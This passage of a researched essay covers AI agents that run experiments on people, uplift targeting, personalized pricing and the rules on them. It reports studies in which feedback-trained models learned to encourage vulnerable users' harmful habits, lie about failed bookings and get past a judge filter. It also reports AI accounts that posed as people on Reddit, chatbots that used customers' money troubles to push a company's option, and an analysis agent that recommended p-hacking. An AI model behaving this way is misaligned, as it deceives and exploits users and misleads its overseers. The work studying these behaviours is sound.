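They did run such a test for a second topic, in which people guess which object a speaker means from a single word. The agents had developed their theories in nine experiments with 1,659 people. The researchers then registered their predictions, recruited 1,225 people for a follow-up experiment, and analyzed the answers of the 1,108 who passed its attention checks. The new theories from two of the three runs beat the best starting theory, and the third run's theory did no better than the starting one.

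How much the best new theory won by depended on the questions. Its lead was 142 points on the half of the questions chosen to separate the theories and 56 on the half chosen at random. Questions picked to expose disagreement can therefore make a new theory look more useful than it would be in ordinary situations. (For the third topic, the system drew on an existing collection of answers and recruited nobody.)

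The experiments also had two bugs, though neither stopped the loop. Because of an error in the template for the coin-flip study, the software never shuffled the questions, so participants saw the most informative ones first. Any fatigue or boredom would have affected the later questions more. The other bug discarded six of the eight surviving theories partway through one run.

Stanford's ethics board had approved the experiments, and all participants completed a consent form. The instructions asked for their honest impressions and didn't mention AI.

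A similar system, AutoCog, studied choices closer to shopping. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, had people choose between two products using ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers set the task, the range of possible experiments and two starting theories. The agents then designed ten online studies with 25 people each and revised the theories as they went.

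In a second run of the same size, the agents proposed that a one-point lead counts for more at the bottom of the scale (1 against 0) than at the top (5 against 4). The researchers registered this prediction and tested it on 100 new people. When one product had a low-end lead and the other had a high-end lead, people chose the one with the low-end lead 58% of the time. The figure would be 50% if position on the scale made no difference. The agents' related prediction that raising all the ratings would weaken people's preferences got weaker support. The preferred option's share fell from 77.4% to 74.5%, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

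This is the best evidence that agents can learn something new about how people choose. But it came from small samples and describes people in general, whereas uplift modeling depends on how they differ.

### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people who, unlike the participants in these studies, had not signed up for research. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Nobody told the users that the accounts were automated, although the forum's norms prohibited undisclosed automation.

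*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reconstructs the experiment's design from the researchers' description and analyzes the comments, which the moderators later released. The experiment had three versions.

- A generic version replied only to the post.
- A personalized version also used the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other AI models had inferred from the user's past posts.
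- A third version used a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

The software wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and an AI judge picked the best one. That reply appeared on the forum after a random delay. The models were instructed not to prioritize ethical considerations. Over four months, the accounts posted 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions.

The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, and the moderators told users on April 26. Jaidka and Ahmed call the experiment "discontinued", but by their own dates it had ended before the moderators heard of it. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". All the accounts lost access to the site, and the study's leader received a formal warning. The backlash stopped publication, and the draft paper disappeared from the web.

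Comparing the generic and personalized versions could have shown how much personal information adds when the same writer produces both, which many studies of tailoring fail to measure. But the released comments aren't labeled by version or model, so outsiders can't make the comparison. Some users also asked how the researchers knew that the accounts they were arguing with belonged to people.

Jaidka and Ahmed therefore studied the content of the comments rather than their effect. About two thirds of the comments either referred to the recipient's identity or claimed an identity for the writer. In total, 43% included a claimed identity, such as a profession or personal history that the software could not have had. First-hand experience appeared as support in 65%, and outside sources in 75%. Disagreement with the user appeared in 93%, which is unsurprising because the forum exists for disagreement.

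Earlier studies of human comments found that most writers made no claim to authority, but those comments came from other discussions, so the comparison is indirect. An AI model did the labeling. Two people checked 400 of its labels for reasoning errors and agreed with about 95%. They had used the same 400 cases to improve its instructions, though, so its accuracy on the rest may be lower. Jaidka and Ahmed single out confirmation bias as one of the most common errors, but in their counts it ranks fifth of eight, at 24% of comments.

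### Agents that tune live products

Commercial agents mostly try to improve average results. The best documented example is A/B Agent, which adjusts the shopping recommendations in a short-video app run by the Chinese company Kuaishou. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports every round of a live test, including the rounds that went badly.

The agent searched records of past experiments, proposed a change to the recommendations and set its parameters. The change went to 10% of the app's traffic, with a control group of the same size. The agent then read the results and proposed the next version. Employees could block a proposal that put the system at risk, but they didn't edit the proposals or judge their benefits. The test subjects were ordinary users, and the researchers don't mention telling them.

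| Version | Days | Change in the feed's sales (confidence interval) | Change in sales across the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, round 1 | 1 | +1.1% (−3.4 to 5.6) | −0.4% |
| Agent, round 2 | 1 | +2.6% (0.2 to 4.9) | −0.1% |
| Agent, round 3 | 2 | +2.9% (0.4 to 5.4) | +0.6% |
| Agent, round 4 | 2 | +3.3% (1.4 to 5.1) | +0.3% |
| Agent, round 5 | 2 | +4.8% (2.4 to 7.3) | +0.2% |
| Engineers, after ten rounds | 14 | +2.7% (−0.2 to 5.6) | +0.4% |

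The agent's last version almost certainly raised the feed's sales, but chance could explain its 2.1-point lead over the engineers. The standard error of that gap is about 1.9 points if the intervals are 95% intervals and the errors are independent. The agent did reach its result in 8 days instead of 14.

None of the changes in platform-wide sales, shown in the last column, differed clearly from zero. The feed may be too small a part of the platform for its gains to show up in the total, or some shoppers may have bought through the feed what they would otherwise have bought elsewhere in the app. In the second case, the 4.8% overstates the extra sales, as attribution figures often do. Rounds of one or two days are also too short to show whether shoppers tire of the new recommendations.

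Other companies describe similar agents. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents at YouTube. One proposes changes to the recommendation model and tests them on past data, and the other decides each day which changes to test live and which tests to stop. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents that propose experiments on a recommender system, write the production code, manage the rollout and judge the A/B test. Both papers were written by the developers of the systems they describe.

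### Why a run of wins says little

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta employees with their experiments but lets them decide whether to launch a change. The team had hoped to automate decisions and even the invention of treatments, but 45% of requests only asked for results.

The language model chooses which analyses to run, and ordinary code calculates every number. This prevents invented figures, but the model can still choose a misleading analysis. In some sessions, it recommended *p-hacking*, which means searching the data until something looks statistically significant. For example, it suggested dropping the days with unfavorable results. Some employees asked for this kind of help directly, with requests such as "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?"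 The team now audits completed sessions for p-hacking.

Suppose a company spends four weeks testing a website change that has no effect. By the usual standard, the test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain. If an agent looks at each week separately, the chance that at least one week shows a gain is 10%. If it also checks ten unrelated measures each week, such as clicks, orders and time on the site, it has 40 chances to find a gain, and the probability of finding at least one rises to 64%. Real measures tend to move together, which lowers the figure. An agent can do this search in seconds, while an analyst might need days.

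A vendor might advertise that its agent has won seven tests out of seven. An agent that made useless changes and searched in this way would win all seven for about one customer in 24, so a vendor with a few dozen customers could expect at least one such success to advertise.

Even if all seven changes helped and each test had an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, all seven tests would succeed only 21% of the time. A perfect record therefore suggests that someone left out the failures or defined a win loosely. Clear wins were also rare when researchers analyzed the phone company's 140 text campaigns one at a time.

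A more useful record would list every test the agent started, with the measure and duration fixed in advance, and include a second test of each winner on new users. Kuaishou's results partly meet this standard because they include a first round with no clear gain.

### The steps of the loop

To learn whom to influence and how, an autonomous system would need to carry out six steps. The table shows the strongest evidence for each.

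| Step | Strongest evidence | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Write treatments | Jiang and colleagues: five versions of a live shopping feed, the last of which raised its sales by 4.8% | AI agent, with people screening for risks |
| Reach people | Prystawski and colleagues: 18 experiments launched on Prolific, with about 2,000 participants | AI agents, using the researchers' templates |
| Randomize | Meta's 3,204 Lift tests, with closely matched groups | Ordinary software |
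| Estimate uplift | Reminders to college students: a causal forest's predictions largely held up on students it had not seen | Researchers, using machine learning |
| Target | LinkedIn's eight-week test: 7.2% more long-term value than with the old targeting system | Automated system that people designed |
| Repeat | Jiang and colleagues: five rounds in eight days, each based on the results of the last | AI agent |

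None of these systems combines all six steps for a behavior with real consequences, such as spending, borrowing or voting. Kuaishou's agent comes close. It changes what people see, tests the change on live shoppers and tries again, but it keeps whatever works best on average and doesn't estimate which shoppers respond. LinkedIn's system estimates uplift for each member and uses that to choose whom to target, but it selects from existing marketing. Auto-Psych and AutoCog write their own questions and repeat their experiments, but they collect survey answers from paid volunteers. The personalized accounts on Reddit wrote for one reader at a time, but they relied on guesses about what would persuade that reader, not on measured effects.

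The missing connection between an agent like Kuaishou's and an uplift model like LinkedIn's looks like ordinary engineering. A company that already had both could feed the agent's new treatments into the model, and it might have little reason to publish the result.

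## What systems learn when people's reactions are the goal

A company with a complete loop would get steadily better at finding people it can move, but the definition of uplift doesn't require that moving them benefit them. In E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], Y can be any outcome the company records, so the formula applies equally to a cured illness and a regretted purchase.

### A loan and a reminder

Suppose a lender texts an offer of an expensive short-term loan to three groups of 1,000 customers. A year later it asks everyone who borrowed whether they are glad they did.

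| Customers | Borrow if texted | Borrow if not texted | Uplift | Extra borrowers | Glad a year later | Sorry a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare lenders first | 5% | 4% | +1 point | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Have an unexpected bill | 9% | 6% | +3 points | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Borrow on impulse, without checking the cost | 10% | 3% | +7 points | 70 | 14 | 56 |

An uplift model ranks the impulsive borrowers first, even if nobody at the lender intends this or knows that the group exists. The model only needs data that correlate with impulsiveness, such as how late at night a customer opens the app and how quickly she taps past the terms.

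But a doctor would want the same ranking. If the text reminds people to take their blood pressure pills, the most forgetful patients may have the highest uplift, and they gain the most from the reminder. Researchers use these methods for such purposes. *Exploring the heterogeneous impacts of Indonesia's conditional cash transfer scheme* uses causal forests and policy trees to study how the program's effect on maternal health care differs between mothers.

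The reply is right about the method, so the question becomes which outcome to measure. The lender could run the same experiment and give each customer a score of +1 for a loan she is glad she took, −1 for a loan she regrets and 0 for no loan. If the text doesn't change how people feel about loans they would have taken anyway, it raises the total score by 6 in the first group and 18 in the second, and lowers it by 42 in the third. A model trained on these scores would rank the impulsive borrowers last. But the lender would have to wait a year and pay for a survey, while purchases and clicks cost nothing to record, and it may earn more from the regretted loans.

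### Training a chatbot on approval

Even without an uplift model, a system can learn which people it can influence. AI companies train chatbots partly on ratings from paid reviewers, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a free alternative. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of what a model learns from user ratings.

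They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model to write more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising. Like a contextual bandit, the procedure tries varied replies and keeps what gets the best reaction.

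The conversations fell into four settings, with about 128,000 different openings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as drinking or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To lie that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
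| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling habit who was thinking of selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to hide it.

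Not everyone in a therapy conversation would reward bad advice, so the researchers next made most of the simulated users rate it poorly. Each conversation came with background notes hinting that the user was either gullible or dependent on the chatbot, or made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

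The notes made this easy, so Williams and colleagues ran further tests in which half the users were vulnerable. In one, the only clue was the user's favorite color, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to target vulnerable users even faster. In another, the opening messages were identical, and the model had to find out during the conversation who was vulnerable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. A model doesn't need to understand what makes someone vulnerable, just as the church fundraising rule could use the elevation of people's homes without anyone knowing quite why it helped.

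### Attempts to prevent it

The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into every round, did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The judge missed much of this, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

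Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on tests of toxicity and of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but the model still encouraged harmful habits in the therapy setting. A random check of real conversations could also easily miss the behavior, because at that 2% rate a sample of 50 would include no vulnerable user 36% of the time.

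The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. A language model playing a gullible person may be easier to win over than any real one. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that always turn out to be enjoyable. They wanted to show that the behavior can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, but even the largest, with 27 billion parameters, is small by today's standards. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer contact makes the manipulation worse.

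They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, from about the same time, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions. The raters were real people, but the study concerned wrong answers rather than encouragement to gamble or steal.

### Later studies of manipulation

Attackers can also exploit user feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

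Companies that deploy a chatbot can also give it a goal directly. Jiang, Li and colleagues (*The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, 2026) tested this with 15 models and 540 everyday decisions between two options. They first recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then told it to get the customer to choose the other. In one case, a customer short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. With a hidden goal of promoting the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

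Fourteen of the models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. To measure this, the researchers wrote pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." In the nine open models, giving the chatbot a goal increased its use of the customer's situation as a sales argument by 10.4 percentage points more when money was tight than when it wasn't. The difference between anxious and calm customers was 6.7 points. Customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject fared slightly better than those who claimed to know it well. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception among the models, pushing the company's option in 2.1% of replies or fewer, whatever the instructions.

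The study measured what the chatbots wrote, not whether it persuaded real customers. It cites an experiment with people by Sabour and colleagues (2026), in which GPT-4o gave advice with a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. A company relying on such ratings would not have noticed a problem.

### The GPT-4o update

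In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers.

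Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of the model's abilities and behavior, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the positive test results, and it decided to release the model.

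OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or a flawed personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' judgment, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

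This case is weaker evidence of targeting than the simulations are. OpenAI describes a model that was too agreeable in general and doesn't report that the model singled out vulnerable people. The company also published no figures from the A/B test and could not say how much each change contributed.

The A/B test probably measured what it was meant to, which was whether users liked the model. Such a test can even count harm as success. Suppose an update raises the share of replies that get a thumbs-up from 10% to 11% for 98% of users, and from 10% to 20% for the other 2%, whose worst ideas it encourages. The average gain is 1.18 points, so the update scores higher than one that raises everyone's share by one point and harms nobody.

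### When the system changes what people want

OpenAI's problem was that users' ratings were a poor guide to what was good for them. A harder problem arises if the system changes what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

1. Designers train an AI system to maximize a score that stands for what a person wants.
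2. What a person wants changes over time.
3. Some of those changes are caused by the system itself.
4. Earlier and later versions of the person may therefore give the same action different scores, and the designers have to decide, knowingly or not, whose scores count.

They conclude that ordinary training can reward a system for changing people in ways those people may not want, and that no simple choice of scores solves the problem.

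In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommendation system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first recommendation scores −100, and each later one scores +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0. If the system shows him a conspiracy theory every day, its total is 0 after two days, +100 after three and +800 after ten. A system that maximizes its total score over three or more days will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected at the start.

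Counting only the original Bob's scores fixes the problem if the system starts making recommendations before he believes in conspiracy theories. If it starts afterward, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he later loses interest, try to draw him back in. Counting only Bob's scores at the end is worse, because the system is then rewarded for changing Bob into someone who approves of whatever it did. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings to this last case, since people rate a reply after it has had a chance to influence them.

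Planning only a day or two ahead would protect Bob, but it would lead to clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less later, so a system that plans only for today will choose it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose scores count, and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The strictest allows only behavior that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no system, which would rule out any action in Bob's case.

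One objection is that the examples are invented. Carroll and colleagues agree that they are, and reply that they only need to prove each approach can fail. That is enough for their conclusion, but a company can't learn from it how often its own system changes what customers want. The phone company's texts changed how people responded to the next text, a much smaller change than turning someone into a conspiracy theorist.

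Another objection is that influence is sometimes the goal, as with a tutor or a therapist. If the system persuades Bob to take up running, he may hate the first run and love the later ones, and the scores could be the same as in the earlier example. Most people would approve of this influence. Carroll and colleagues accept the point and say it supports their argument, because it means that the scores alone can't separate good influence from bad.

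People also have views about how they want to change. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, then asks it to order some. Her first request is a reason to refuse the second, but the formal model can express a wish like that only indirectly, which they list as a limitation. They also remark that people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change, and they hope AI systems can learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

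Their definition of influence resembles uplift. A system influences people if their wants develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. A company could estimate the average influence by keeping a control group for a year and asking both groups what they want, such as how much they would like to gamble. It would still have to judge whether the change was for the better.

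### Who gains from personalized prices

Economists use *consumer surplus* as a rough measure of whether customers are better off. It is the difference between the most a customer would pay and the price she pays. A customer willing to pay $400 who pays $327 has a surplus of $73, and one who doesn't buy has none.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) measured how personalized prices affect consumer welfare at ZipRecruiter, a website employers use to find staff. In 2015, the company offered each of 7,867 potential customers one of ten monthly prices at random, ranging from $19 to $399, when its usual price was $99. The researchers trained a model on the answers employers gave when they registered, such as their location and the benefits they offered staff, to predict how each would respond to different prices.

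| Pricing | Monthly price | Expected revenue per potential customer | Total consumer surplus, compared with the best single price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 | |
| Personalized | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | −25% |
| Personalized, at most $499 | $126 to $499 | $42.21 | −2% |

Personalized prices raised expected revenue by 19% and lowered consumer surplus by a quarter, but 63% of the employers would have paid less than $327. The losses fell on the employers willing to pay the most, which tended to be larger companies. If a dollar counts for more when it goes to a customer with little surplus, personalized prices can be better overall.

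A second experiment, on new customers, tested the version with the $499 limit. Revenue averaged $41.59 per potential customer with personalized prices, $37.79 with a single price of $249 and $22.57 at the old price of $99. Personalized prices probably did earn more than the single $249 price, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069).

The finding that most customers gained depends on comparing the personalized prices with a price of $327. Dubé and Misra chose $327 because they expected a company to discover in time that it was charging too little. The model's personalized prices were all higher than the old price of $99, so no customer would have done better than at that price. Compared with the $249 that ZipRecruiter adopted, personalized prices with the limit lowered consumer surplus by 11%. The 25% loss is also less certain than it looks, because about a quarter of the unlimited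 prices exceeded $399, the highest price in the experiment, and the model extrapolated customers' responses to them.

Giving the company less data didn't always help customers. Dubé and Misra simulated pricing based on 62 combinations of the registration answers, and all of them left customers with less total surplus than the best single price. Customers lost more when the model could use only the benefits an employer offered than when it could also use the type of company and the number of job openings.

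### Removing bias from targeting

Targeting can also accidentally favor one group over another. The usual precaution is to delete sensitive facts such as race or gender from the data. Ascarza and Israeli (2022), in *Eliminating Unintended Bias in Personalized Policies Using Bias-Eliminating Adapted Trees (BEAT)*, explain that this doesn't work because other facts in the data are correlated with the deleted ones, so the model can still favor a group. The company can no longer detect this favoritism, and in some cases the bias grows.

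Suppose half of a shop's customers are women, and the shop can send a discount to half of its customers. Women make up 80% of the customers in the north of the city and 20% in the south. The discount raises purchases by 5 percentage points in the north and 3 in the south. An uplift model will choose the north even if it has no data on gender, and 80% of the discounts will go to women. Now suppose the discount also raises purchases by 4.5 points among new customers and 3.5 among old ones, and that men and women are equally likely to be new. If the shop sends the discount to new customers instead, men and women get equal shares, and the average uplift falls by half a point.

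Ascarza and Israeli's method, BEAT, adapts the causal forest to use only the differences in uplift that are unrelated to the protected facts, so the company has to keep those facts to train it. They tested it in simulations and in an online experiment with 3,146 people. *Responsible Uplift Modeling* (Idan and Li, 2025) also proposes uplift models designed with fairness in mind and reports promising results on real data.

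An equal share of a treatment is good only if the treatment is good. A balanced version of the lender's model would still send its texts to impulsive borrowers, but it would choose them equally from every protected group.

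## Rules on experimenting on and targeting people

Suppose the lender has an AI agent run its texting campaign. The agent randomizes the offers, learns who responds and texts those people again. No single law covers all of these steps. Research ethics rules govern some experiments, consumer and AI law limits how a company may influence people, and data protection law limits what it may do with their records.

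### When an experiment counts as research

The main US rules for experiments on people are in the Common Rule, a regulation that about 20 federal departments and agencies have adopted. A study under the rule normally needs the participants' informed consent and approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board. The board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable otherwise.

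The Common Rule applies to studies that US federal agencies conduct or pay for, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Most company A/B tests fall outside it because the company pays for them and only wants to know which version of its own page sells more. Neither condition depends on how the test affects people. Stanford's ethics board had to approve the experiments in which AI agents asked paid volunteers about coin flips, but an American shopping app could let an agent adjust its feed, as Kuaishou did, without anyone's approval. Maryland law extends the Common Rule to all research on people in the state, whoever pays, though a company there can still argue that its test isn't research.

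Facebook's best-known experiment fell into this gap. For a week in January 2012, the company experimented on 689,003 people. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another, and compared them with users who had posts hidden at random. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, while people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest change was about one word in a thousand.

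The researchers did not ask users for consent, relying instead on the data policy that people accept when they open an account. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal's editor published an expression of concern, writing that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but that the study may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out.

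### Why people object to tests

Facebook could have made the same change to everybody's feed without an experiment, and probably few people would have noticed. In 16 studies with 5,873 people, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they accept either policy for everyone. In one scenario, a hospital director can print a safety checklist on doctors' badges or hang it up as a poster. Many participants accepted either policy for all patients, but considered it inappropriate to assign patients to one or the other at random to see which saved more lives. People with scientific training objected just as strongly.

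Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) disputed this in *Critical Condition*. In their studies of corporate experiments, people disliked an experiment no more than the worst policy in it. Meyer's group then showed that many people object to an experiment even when they approve of both its policies. In practice, an experiment that includes an unpleasant treatment will draw objections on either account, and some harmless experiments will too.

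This gives companies a reason to test quietly or not at all, and not testing also harms people. Without a control group, the South American phone operator might have judged its calls a success and expanded a campaign that was driving customers away.

### Manipulation and targeting in European law

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behavior and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

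The ban on manipulation also applies only if people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Persuadables are defined in nearly the same way, so a company's own control group could provide evidence that this happened. The control group can't be used to tell which borrowers a text swayed, but the ban covers effects on groups as well as individuals.

The lender might not violate either ban anyway. A truthful text is hardly deceptive, even if it goes to people who don't check the cost of a loan. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't require deception, but impulsiveness isn't one of the vulnerabilities the Act lists. Customers with an unexpected bill come closer because of their economic situation, though most of them were glad of the loan. The Act's preamble recognizes that harm can accumulate over time, but one regretted $30 purchase is very unlikely to count as significant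 harm.

Other European rules limit the data that companies may use for targeting. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to people they know to be minors, and from showing anyone advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions. The Act doesn't apply to a lender that texts its own customers.

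The rules for political advertising are stricter. Since October 2025, anyone targeting political ads online in the EU may use only data collected from the person being targeted, with that person's separate consent to this use, and may not profile people on sensitive facts. A campaign like Acronym's, which scored voters as leaning toward Biden or Trump, would be unlawful there without a very different data source. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU instead of adapting to the rules, so campaigns and researchers lost the platforms' tools for testing them.

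Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can stop a company from using their data for direct marketing, including related profiling, at any time. They also have a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract or a law requires it or they have explicitly consented. Most advertising doesn't have such effects, but in 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities described a case similar to the lender's campaign that could. In their example, a company repeatedly shows advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty, who may borrow and fall further into debt.

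### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would cover more of these cases. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules on manipulative design, personalization and addictive features. The Commission expects the measures to prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the law would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

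EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 of the act would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but it covers only platforms and excludes practices that other laws regulate. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface and wouldn't require significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

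The articles on targeting are narrower. Article 12 would extend the platforms' two advertising bans to other traders. Article 13 would ban personalized prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. The Commission's impact assessment had favored a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves it out.

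The knowledge requirement works poorly for uplift models. The lender's model can single out impulsive borrowers without anyone at the company noticing, so the company could truthfully say that it knew of no vulnerable customers.

The proposal's general test of unfairness does define vulnerability more broadly, clarifying that it can result from someone's circumstances as well as from age or disability. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this clarification but leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from AI agents and personalized prices. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal still leaves users to do too much of the work of protecting themselves.

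### Personalized prices in the United States

American lawmakers have concentrated on prices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported in January 2025 that grocers, clothing companies and others were using outside firms to individualize online prices, with data that included shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left items in a virtual cart. In August 2026 the FTC voted 2-0 to release a draft policy on personalized pricing for comment. *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman said the agency lacks the authority to ban the practice in all circumstances, but that companies could break the law by hiding it. The trade group NetChoice asked the FTC to withdraw the draft, arguing that the agency had no evidence of a widespread problem, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026).

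States have gone further. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counted more than 100 state and federal bills on data-driven pricing that year. The table draws mainly on *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a September summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Sellers must disclose that an algorithm set the price using the customer's personal data | In force since November 2025 |
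| New York State | Broad ban on prices based on personal data | Passed in June 2026; the governor has until the end of the year to sign or veto it |
| Maryland | Large food stores and delivery services may not use personal data to charge someone more for untaxed food | In force since October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services may not personalize prices; other online sellers must disclose increases | From July 2027 |
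| New Jersey | No prices for groceries based on personal data | From August 2027 |

The New York City Council also approved a ban in November, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. Novak (2026) reports in *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* that a California bill passed both houses but missed the deadline for its final vote.

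These laws mostly restrict targeting rather than experiments. A shop that assigns prices at random isn't using personal data to set them. The restrictions begin to apply when it uses the results to choose a price for each customer.

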